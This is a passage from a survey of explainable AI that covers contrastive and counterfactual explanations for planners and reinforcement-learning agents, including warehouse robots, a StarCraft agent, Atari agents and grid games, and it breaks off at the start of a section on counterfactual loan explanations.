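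The cost is the total time, and the planner finds an optimal plan that takes 20 minutes. Jerry moves both pallets.

| Jerry's action | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Load pallet 1 at shelf 3 | 2 |
| Drive past shelves 4 and 5 to shelf 6 | 9 |
| Unload pallet 1 | 1.5 |
| Load pallet 2 | 2 |
| Drive to shelf 1 | 4 |
| Unload pallet 2 | 1.5 |

Meanwhile, Tom sets up shelf 6 and then shelf 1. It then drives on to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do.

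A user might well ask why Tom makes that last trip. Krarup and colleagues' program treats this as "Why make the trip rather than not make it?" It forbids the trip, has the planner solve the task under that restriction, and shows the two plans side by side with their costs. Without the trip, the job takes 23.5 minutes. Tom would be blocking shelf 1, so Tom goes back and fetches pallet 2 itself while Jerry waits at shelf 5 with pallet 1.

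The question is contrastive, but the answer is a what-if explanation. To learn the reason for the trip, the user has to compare the two plans and notice that Tom was clearing the way for Jerry.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places this method on the counterfactual rung of Pearl's ladder. That fits a plan the robots have already carried out. Before they start, there are no actual events to reimagine, so the question is closer to one about an intervention.

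### From a question to a constraint

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, 157 of them why-questions. The researchers sorted 151 of these into seven types, each of which corresponds to a constraint on the planner.

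| Question | Constraint | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | Leave A out | 75 |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | Do B at this point | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | Include A | 17 |
| Why A before B? | Reverse the order | 10 |
| Why is A outside a certain period? | Allow A only in that period | 6 |
| Why A at this time? | Do A earlier or later by a stated amount | 6 |
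| Why is A not done in a certain period? | Do A in that period | 2 |

For two of the three animations, participants could ask only about decisions in the plan, which favoured why-questions, but 65 of the 67 questions about the other animation were why-questions too. Participants had just watched the whole plan, so they had little need to ask what happened.

Only 35 of the 157 why-questions (22%) named another action that the person had expected, a slightly smaller share than in the household robot survey. For many of the others, the foil was not doing the action. Such a foil does little to narrow down an explanation in the philosophical debate, but replanning makes it specific, because a planner that may not use an action has to find something else to do.

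The program must then express the constraint in a form the planner can read. Most planners use a version of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which has no direct way to require that a plan include a particular action. Suppose the user asks why Tom does not load pallet 2. The program adds a new fact to the model, has-loaded(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6), which is false at the start and becomes true when Tom loads the pallet. It then adds this fact to the goal:

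at(pallet 1, shelf 6) and at(pallet 2, shelf 1) and has-loaded(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6).

Only plans in which Tom loads pallet 2 can now reach the goal. The planner again returns the 23.5-minute plan. To forbid an action, the program instead adds a fact that is true at the start, becomes false if a robot performs the action, and must still be true at the end. The planner needs no changes, and the program checks every new plan against the original model.

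A constraint can fail to match what the user had in mind. If someone asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, the planner returns a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up the shelf but nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint that required the action to contribute to the goal. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again.

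### Impossible and cheaper alternatives

A small change to the foil can make the goal unreachable. Tom could load pallet 2 when the user let the planner choose the time, but suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 instead of loading pallet 2 at that moment. Here the program keeps the plan up to that point, substitutes the user's action, and plans from there. Tom is now carrying pallet 2 and Jerry is carrying pallet 1, but no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, and neither can put its pallet down, so they can never reach the goal.

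Krarup and colleagues' program reports only that it found no plan, and leaves the user to work out why. It also cannot distinguish a task that has no solution from one that the planner failed to solve in time. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a car's speed. Sarwar also changes the model and plans again, but when the planner finds no plan, another program tries to prove that none exists within set bounds. This matters particularly for these systems, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

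The alternative can also turn out to be faster than the original plan. Suppose the planner had stopped early and proposed the 23.5-minute plan, in which Tom carries pallet 2. When the user asks why Tom loads that pallet, the program rules out that action, and the planner finds the 20-minute plan, in which Jerry carries both pallets.

A cheaper alternative proves that the original plan was not optimal. Let S be the set of all valid plans and S_φ the set of those that also satisfy the user's constraint φ. Since every plan in S_φ is also in S,

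min cost over S_φ ≥ min cost over S.

Adding the constraint cannot have made a better plan possible, so the planner must have missed one that was already available. The correct answer to "Why didn't you do it my way?" is "Because I didn't find that plan." The user should take the better plan and be more sceptical of the planner's other proposals.

A slower alternative is weaker evidence against the user's idea, because the planner may have missed a better way to carry it out. The 23.5-minute time is decisive only if no plan that includes the idea is faster.

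Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 problems from planning competitions. On the harder problems, many of the constraints from these questions led to better plans, although the planner had the same time limit with and without them. In one case, the new plan was a third shorter than the original. A constraint can help by ruling out parts of the search where the planner would otherwise waste time.

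The planner usually answered quickly. For each of the 12 problems, the median question added less than four seconds to the time needed to find a first plan. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions. Thirty of these failures came from questions that removed an action, probably because short plans contain few unnecessary actions. The researchers also asked up to 12 questions in a row about each of 30 problems, keeping all the earlier constraints, and 20 problems were still solvable at the end. Random questions are a reasonable test of speed, but they cannot show how often a person's suggestion would improve a plan.

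### Whether a cost comparison explains anything

One objection to this method is that a cost comparison may show that one plan is better but not why. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), an earlier description of the approach, defines the explanation as a list of the actions kept, removed and added, along with the difference in cost, none of which is a reason why one plan is better.

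Participants in Krarup and colleagues' second study made much the same complaint. Twenty volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the questioning useful. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and the others saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. But participants who had the highlighting still asked, in written comments, for "the logic behind the reason" for an action and an argument for choosing it over the alternatives.

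The study is better evidence for highlighting than for replanning, because both groups could ask questions and see new plans. It also measured satisfaction, not whether people understood the plan. The reported p-value of about one in ten million is far too small for a t of 5.57 with 20 people, apparently because the analysis treated each person's several ratings as if they came from different people.

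But even a bare statement about cost can be useful if the user does not know what the planner minimises. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people robot routes on three grid maps with different explanations. Some explanations stated only the move, such as "We move east at grid 10." Others added that the move led to the shortest route, or that it left the most flexibility later.

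These reasons came from comparing the available moves. In the researchers' example, each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays in place. The expected remaining distance is about 5.7 squares if the robot tries to go east and 9.7 if it tries to go south. This four-square difference supports the "shortest route" reason and makes grid 10 a *critical* state, one where the choice of move matters.

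People said they understood a move better when the explanation cited either the shortest route or flexibility. Citing the shortest route also increased their trust that the explanation was correct, but citing flexibility made little difference. Explaining only the critical moves saved time but lowered people's ratings of their understanding. While 58% of people preferred a description of every move, 26% preferred only the critical ones. These are people's opinions of their own understanding, but they suggest that "because it is shorter" explains something to a person who might otherwise think the robot was avoiding pedestrians.

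A penalty is less informative when it combines several concerns. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) keeps them separate in a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program has 20 *policies*, rules about what it should do, and each violation adds penalty points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Leaving a shift understaffed adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so assigning one nurse to a night shift that needs three adds 7.

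When someone asks why Zelda has a particular Saturday off, the program forbids that day off and makes a new schedule, much as Krarup and colleagues' program does. But it answers by naming the policy that the new schedule violates, which is that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday. A manager can assess that reason and, if necessary, overrule it.

The program is less reliable when it cannot finish its search. When a user asked why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the program did not find an optimal schedule within five seconds, so it used the latest schedule it had found. In that schedule, Yanni works a night shift instead of her preferred day shift. The program's explanation was that all possible schedules with Howard on the day shift would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish. Its only caveat was that other schedules might violate different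 policies. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case and three wanted more about Zelda's.

Naming a violated policy does not help in the warehouse, where only time matters. But the model does contain the reason for Tom's trip. Jerry can drive to shelf 1 only if the shelf is free, and Tom's departure frees it. A program could follow such links between effects and preconditions and report "Tom leaves shelf 1 so that Jerry can get there." Krarup and colleagues suggest using such causal links in future work. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), which describes how to explain why a user's suggestion is impossible, also leaves suggestions that are possible but too inefficient for later work. The objection therefore applies to the existing program, but not to replanning in general.

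### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Replanning accepts the user's suggestion and shows where it leads. *Model reconciliation* instead looks for the mistaken belief that made the suggestion seem sensible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about this danger sees no need to tuck in the arm.

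The user's model lacks three facts that the robot's model includes: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot could list all three, but the first is enough, because once the user knows it, the robot's plan is the best one in the user's model too.

In general, the program looks for the smallest set of corrections E for which

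C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E),

where π is the robot's plan, M is the user's model, C is the cost of π in the corrected model, and C* is the cost of the best plan in that model. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), this makes the explanation contrastive, because the corrections justify the plan over the foil even if the user never stated one.

The smallest explanation may stop working when the user learns more about the robot's model. If the user later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define *monotonic* explanations, which are usually longer but continue to work whatever else the user learns about the model.

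In the warehouse, reconciliation could replace "no plan found" with "A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet," which is a much better answer for a user who did not know the rule. But the method needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs, and the 2017 version assumes that the program already has one. It also assumes that the user can plan as well as the machine. A user who knows every rule of the warehouse may still not see why Tom should drive to shelf 2. Replanning is more useful in that case because there is no false belief to correct. Krarup and colleagues' method needs no record of the user's beliefs, though the user and the planner must share a vocabulary.

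People explain plans by correcting each other's beliefs, at least when asked to in an experiment. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) gave participants a route through a disaster site and a teammate's outdated map. Participants had to mark changes on the map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. Twelve participants got no further instructions, and most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest set of changes that justified the route. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

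### What developers ask

The people who build and run planners have questions that neither method covers. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with four experts on planning for many robots or game characters at once, and questionnaires from ten more. The experts' work included warehouses, mines and computer games.

Some of their questions resembled those in Krarup and colleagues' study, such as why a robot took one path when the user expected another, or why it waited so long. Others were about patterns across many plans, such as why the same area always becomes congested. Developers also asked why one algorithm does better than another on a particular map, and why they need so many robots. Forbidding one action in one plan cannot answer these broader questions.

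The experts also criticised sample explanations for focusing on a single robot. In a warehouse with hundreds of robots, one that blocks a path can delay a second, which delays a third. Several experts wanted explanations to identify the *core event* that started the delays. A comparison of two long plans could list dozens of changed actions without distinguishing that event from its consequences.

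Most real planning problems of this size are too large to solve optimally, so the experts expected many explanations to be about the algorithm. A robot may take a detour because the planner gave other robots priority or discarded a good route too early in its search. These are how-explanations, which a developer needs when a user's alternative turns out to be better than the planner's own plan. Replanning shows that the planner missed the better plan, but the developer has to examine the search to find out why.

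## A StarCraft player and other agents trained by trial and error

A planner can work out a user's alternative because it has a model of the task. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such model and no list of goals or plans. Training gives them a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each *state*, or situation.

Policies often depend on *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A neural network usually computes these estimates, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A faithful answer to "Why did you move east?" might therefore be "Because moving east has a Q-value of −0.411." In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed people robots that gave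 answers like this. The 84 participants who knew little about machine learning rated the answers 1.94 out of 10 for usefulness.

The answer contains no goal because the policy doesn't store one. Developers express the goal through the reward, for example as points for winning, and training turns it into a network's internal numbers. A better answer requires information from outside the policy.

### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

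In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) add a graph of how the game works. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, and attack. Nine variables describe its situation, including how many workers, depots, barracks and units it has and how many enemy units and buildings it has destroyed.

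The graph is a structural causal model with an action added to each arrow, so that one variable influences the other only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of units only through "train a unit", and the number of units affects the enemy's losses only through "attack". No arrows lead out of the two variables for enemy losses, so Madumal and colleagues treat them as the reward, which gives the explanation a goal that people can understand.

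People draw the arrows, and a program learns the equations. For each action during training, the program stores the action, the states before and after it, and the reward. It then fits the equations to these records by regression. Each record updates only the equations for the action it contains. For instance, a record of the agent building a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

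To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. More depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the path were longer, the explanation would include only the first variable, the last one before the reward, and the reward.

The program answers a "why not" question by comparing two paths. Suppose the agent builds a depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the actual situation with one in which, according to the model, building barracks would have been the better choice.

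| Variable | Actual value | Value favouring barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Own units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs. The program puts this difference into a template and answers that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

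This sentence omits the most useful result of the comparison, which is that the agent has one depot and would need three before barracks became the better choice. The goal it mentions explains little, because barracks serve the same goal. Under Lipton's difference condition, the answer should give the numbers and leave out the goal: "I have only one depot. With three, I would have built barracks."

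The paper does not make clear where the three comes from. Its formal definition recalculates only the variables after barracks on the path, and the number of depots is not one of them. The three is probably the learned equation's estimate of how many depots the agent usually has when it has 12 workers.

That reading fits the way Madumal and colleagues tested their equations. They compared each variable's actual value with its predicted value and assumed the agent's next action would be the one linked to the largest gap. This correctly predicted 94.7% of the StarCraft agent's actions. The best results for four simpler tasks ranged from about 70% to 86%, but accuracy was only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method handles poorly.

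These figures matter because the graph describes the game, and the agent's network does not use it. An explanation could be right about what depots are good for even if the agent built one for another reason. The explanation would then be a justification in Miller's sense. Accurate predictions make this less likely for the StarCraft agent but do not rule it out.

### Predicting the StarCraft agent

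Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, in four groups of 30, who each watched five clips of the agent playing. The first group received no explanations, and the second was told only a variable that the action was likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations described above, and the fourth received a version with more detailed actions. People who received causal explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and saw the relevant part of the graph next to the answer.

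Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

Someone who chose "I don't know" every time would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. The causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) or the relevant variable alone (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others.

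People also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones, on a five-point scale, for completeness, satisfaction and level of detail. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures that improved. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

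The causal explanations also taught people how StarCraft works, which would help them predict any competent player. The study cannot separate this benefit from a better understanding of this particular agent. People's self-rated experience with StarCraft did not correlate significantly with their scores, which is some evidence that knowing the game was not enough to score well.

The method's main limitation is that someone has to draw the graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can easily specify which variables influence which, and check the graph against data. That is reasonable for nine variables in a game with known rules. It is much harder for an agent that plays from images, because its developers may not know which features the network has learned to use. If the agent relies on something outside the graph, the explanation cannot include it.

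### Game frames that change the agent's move

A *counterfactual state* is a slightly changed version of the current state in which the agent would act differently. Producing one does not require a causal graph. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate such states as pictures for agents that play Atari games. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. The program draws the same scene without one of the enemies, and in that scene the agent would move right.

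The agent's network turns each picture into 256 numbers and then turns these into a probability for each action. Olson and colleagues' program works in four steps:

1. An *encoder* compresses the picture into 16 numbers. Training pushes it to leave out anything from which another network could guess the agent's action.
2. A *generator* learns to redraw the picture from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers contain little about the action, the generator has to use the probabilities to draw the parts of the scene that go with it.
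3. The program searches for a similar internal state in which the agent would choose a different action.
4. The generator draws a new picture from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

The search in the third step can be written as

minimise ‖z′ − z‖², subject to the agent choosing a′,

where z is a compressed version of the agent's actual internal state, z′ is the new one, and a′ is the alternative action. "Smallest change" therefore means the smallest change inside the agent's network, which may not be the smallest change on the screen. Simply setting the probability of a′ to 100% could produce unrealistic pictures.

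Even with this search, some pictures show impossible situations. One from the game Seaquest contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one. The procedure also doesn't check that the agent would choose a′ when given the finished picture.

Thirty people rated how real the pictures looked, from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the program 1.93. Olson and colleagues report no significant difference between the real and generated frames, but a gap of almost one point is large on this scale.

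In a second study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents had a fault. For one agent, Olson and colleagues had hidden the part of the screen showing its own ship. Both agents scored about the same, and people could not reliably pick out the faulty one from videos. The researchers chose this task because earlier work had found that people struggled to predict what such agents would do, sometimes doing worse than chance.

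After watching the videos and making a first guess, participants looked at ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation showed the original frame and a changed frame, and highlighted the differences. Half the participants saw changed frames that had been generated. The rest saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million stored frames. Participants noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to, saw a chart of their answers, and guessed again.

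| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Also identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

The generated frames for the faulty agent never changed the ship's position, and this became noticeable after several examples. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people could not tell which difference mattered. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement for the group that saw real frames, but the counts show a decline that was not statistically significant. Both groups saw the chart of their own answers, so the chart alone cannot explain the success of the group that saw generated frames.

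This is strong evidence that counterfactual states can help people find out what an agent ignores. Madumal and colleagues' graph would be less useful here, because the ship's position affects the game whether or not the agent can see it. The study also shows that it is risky to rely on people's opinions of explanations, since all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the group that did worse after seeing them.

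### States that look close but are out of reach

Two states of a game can look almost the same and still be many moves apart. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses a game on a five-by-five grid in which the agent has to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls can block the middle column. The agent can chop them down, with a larger penalty for walls, but they may reappear.

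Suppose the dragon is one row above the agent, and someone asks why the agent didn't shoot. If the dragon were one square lower, the agent would have a clear shot. That state differs from the actual one in a single feature, but the agent cannot reach it because none of its actions move the dragon. The agent would also have a clear shot if it were one square higher, and it can get there in one move. A method that only counts changed features treats both states as equally close to the actual one.

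Whether it matters that the state is unreachable depends on what the explanation is for. The state still shows that the agent shoots when it is in line with the dragon, and Olson and colleagues' participants needed only this sort of information to find the faulty agent. But a person who wants to get the agent to shoot needs a reachable state.

In a research plan, Gajcin (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposes three measures for finding better counterfactual states:

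- *Reachability*: the smallest number of actions needed to get there.
- *Cost-efficiency*: the lowest total cost of those actions. Walking around a wall may be cheaper than chopping it down.
- *Stochastic certainty*: the probability that the agent will choose the desired action on arrival, despite chance events on the way, such as a tree growing back.

Gajcin and Dusparic's program RACCER uses reachability and certainty but replaces cost with *fidelity*, which is how likely the agent is to take that path under its own policy. For example, an agent might need a key to open a door and almost always pick the blue one. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it is a poor guide to how this agent behaves.

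RACCER searches through possible sequences of moves and gives each a penalty. With equal weights, the penalty is

L = R + F + S,

where R is the length of the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the policy would choose those actions, and S is 1 minus the probability of the desired outcome. Suppose a sequence has two actions, which the policy would choose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. F is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the agent shoots at the end in nine of ten simulations, S is 0.1. With an R of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.8. RACCER returns the state with the lowest penalty among those in which the agent chooses the desired action.

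Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which, like Olson and colleagues' program, generates states with a neural network. In the dragon game, only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's states led the agent to choose the requested action, and only 76% were possible under the rules. All of RACCER's states met both requirements, but RACCER found a state for only about 75% of requests. In about two thirds of its failures, a well-trained agent would never have chosen the requested action.

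In a user study, 121 people saw explanations from one of the two programs and then predicted the agents' actions in new states. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the others (p = 0.0185). They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. Their ratings for trustworthiness, reliability and actionability were not significantly higher. The actionability result is disappointing because RACCER was designed to find states that people can bring about.

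The improvement in predictions was about half a question in ten. The study shows that RACCER's explanations are better than GANterfactual-RL's, but it can't show whether either program's explanations are better than none, because every group received explanations. Participants also had to say which of two agents preferred cheap routes and which preferred fast ones. RACCER's group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, a difference that was not significant. Neither group did much better than guessing, so people could often predict an agent's next move without understanding its preferences.

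### "Even if" explanations and a larger task

An "even if" explanation cites a semi-factual, a change that would not alter the outcome. An example in the dragon game would be "Even if there had been another tree behind the agent, it would still have shot the dragon."

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, developed SGRL, a program that generates these explanations for learned policies. It looks for a large change that leaves the outcome the same, because it is unsurprising when a tiny change has no effect. The change must still be plausible and reachable.

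Gajcin's main example is a farming task in which someone asks why the fruit is not heavier. One answer, about the past, is that the fruit would weigh the same even if it had rained more. Another, about the future, is that the weight will not change even if the farmer waters the plants more from now on. Only the second concerns something the farmer controls, and it could save some wasted effort.

People rated SGRL's explanations highly but did not understand the agent significantly better with them than with an existing method's explanations. This may be because an "even if" explanation rules out one factor without identifying the one that mattered. Such an explanation could be more useful to someone who already suspects the wrong cause.

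Most of these tests used small games, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tried four counterfactual programs on a simulation of bike sharing in New York. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations, and 38 features describe each state. *RACCER-Advance* looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and *RACCER-Rewind* looks for past actions that would have led to one.

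| Program | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14–16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | About 26 | 82% |
| RACCER (original search) | None | 191 seconds | About 12 | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | About 22 | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | About 23 | 100% |

An implausible state might have more bikes at a station than the station can hold. The RACCER programs avoid such states by using only states that the simulation can reach, but their users would have to wait for an answer.

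The number of changed features may be a bigger problem than the waiting time. Even the best program changed about 12 of the 38 features, and a person would have trouble telling which of these changes mattered, as Olson and colleagues' participants did with the real game frames. The programs also accepted any change in the agent's decision, even moving nine bikes instead of ten, but a manager who asks why the agent did not send bikes to a particular station needs an answer about that station. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

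### Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Counterfactual states show which features of a situation led to an action, but people often want to know what the action was for. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that a good explanation of an agent needs some notion of its objectives. If no goal is stated, one way to convey the objectives is to describe what the agent expects to happen next.

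In 2018, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues proposed contrastive explanations based on expected consequences. Their method repeatedly simulates what would follow from the current state, so that a user can compare the results of different choices. Yau, Russell and Hadfield point out in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) that simulated outcomes may differ from what the agent learned to expect during training, because it may have learned from unusual experiences or in a different environment.

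Q-values alone do not reveal these expectations, because different expected futures can give the same Q-value. Suppose two agents playing blackjack are each considering taking another card. A win is worth 1, a draw 0, and a loss −1. Players lose immediately, or "go bust", if their cards total more than 21.

| Expected result | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 50% | 50% |
| Draw | 10% | 10% |
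| Lose to the dealer | 10% | 30% |
| Go bust | 30% | 10% |
| Q-value | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agents have the same Q-value but different expectations. Yau and colleagues use a similar argument about a small task with two equally rewarding routes to prove that no method can in general recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training.

They therefore record the expectations during training. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, their program makes a matching update to a *belief map*, which stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there. The map and the Q-value are consistent if

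Q(s, a) = Σ H(s′, a′) × R(s′, a′),

where H is the expected number of times the agent will take action a′ in state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if later rewards do. R is the reward for taking that action there. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds for agents that store their Q-values in a table, as long as the table and the map both start at zero. They have no such guarantee for neural networks.

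The belief map exposed a mistake in one blackjack agent, which had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. The agent stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. A simulation with a normal supply of cards would show what happens after taking another card, but not what the agent wrongly expected to happen.

Subtracting one belief map from another gives a contrastive explanation. For an agent driving a simulated taxi, comparing the maps for the two best actions in one state showed that they led to different but equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. The maps are easiest to read in small tasks like this, and Yau and colleagues did not test them on people.

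### Chances of success

Cruz and colleagues reduce the expected consequences to a single number, the probability that the robot will complete its task. A robot might explain that it moved right "because it has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table". People with little knowledge of machine learning rated these explanations at 7.56 out of 10, compared with 1.94 for Q-values. The 22 participants with the most self-reported expertise also preferred the probabilities, but by a much smaller margin (8.36 compared with 7.33 for Q-values).

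Some answers also gave the probability for the action the user had asked about. For example, a robot said that moving right had no chance of reaching the table, while moving straight was certain to reach it. People with little expertise rated these contrastive answers slightly higher than answers about one action (7.88 versus 7.25), while the experts slightly preferred the simpler ones. The study's significance tests compared each score only with the middle of the scale, so they don't show whether these differences are reliable.

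The percentages sound more objective than they are. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability of success directly from the Q-value:

P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1,

where R is the total reward for completing the task, and P may not fall below 0 or rise above 1. With a Q-value of 0.621 and a reward of 1, the result is 0.897, the 89.7% in the example. The answer contains the same information as the Q-value in more familiar units. But a listener will probably take it to mean that the robot succeeds about nine times out of ten, which nobody has measured in this case. The study also asked only how useful people found the explanations, not whether they understood or predicted the robot better.

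### The combination that people ranked last

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested understanding and preference together. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, giving each different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched each agent in four situations, then judged which of two rewards it cared about more. They saw one of these explanations:

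- *Outcome video*: a what-if explanation that shows what the car did next, alongside what it would have done after its second-best action.
- *Reward bars*: a why-explanation that divides the Q-value of the chosen action into the parts expected from each reward.
- *Both*: the video, with reward bars for both actions.

The first study had 115 participants after exclusions. Three groups each saw a different type of explanation, and a fourth saw the situations without any of these explanations. In the second study, 49 people saw all three types.

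| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – |
| Outcome video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Combining the reward bars with the video did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. The bars show the agent's expected rewards, and the video shows how it acts to get them. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than guessing, but guessing between two answers should be right half the time. Either the scoring was stricter than their description suggests, or only the combination beat chance.

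In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the video first and 53% ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". Everyone saw the combination after the other explanations, so practice may have improved their answers and tiredness may have lowered their opinion of it. Practice cannot explain the first study's result, because each participant in that study saw only one type of explanation.

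Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations in either study. In the first study, the group that received no explanation gave the fewest correct answers but had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7.

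## A refused loan and what would have changed the decision

Counterfactual game states help onlookers work out what an agent responds to. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan has more at stake, and may want to dispute the decision or be approved next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies use counterfactual statements to explain automated decisions to such people. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have been offered the loan if they earned £45,000.

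### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter and colleagues preferred counterfactual explanations to how-explanations for two main reasons. First, few applicants could follow an account of what a neural network's internal values do. A modern network can have millions of them, and even the small one in their paper, with 40 neurons, has 941 weights. Second, companies want to keep their scoring rules secret, to protect their business and to stop applicants from gaming the rules. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant and leaves out the steps in between.

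They also thought counterfactual explanations were safer than methods such as LIME, which build a simple approximation of the model around a single case. The approximation can be badly wrong for other cases, and a layperson cannot tell where it stops working. A counterfactual explanation covers much less, but it describes the model itself. The bank or an auditor can check it by entering the changed details and looking at the result.

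Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to serve three purposes:

1. helping people *understand* why the company reached a decision;
2. giving them grounds to *contest* it;
3. showing them what they could *alter* to get a different result in future.

Like Miller's contrastive explanations, a counterfactual explanation describes the program and need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the bank does not need to know what causes what outside its program. This works for the first two purposes but causes problems for the third.

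### Finding the nearest successful application

Suppose a bank scores applications with the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves any score of at least 4. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 scores only 2.

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Higher income | 5 | 2 | 4 |
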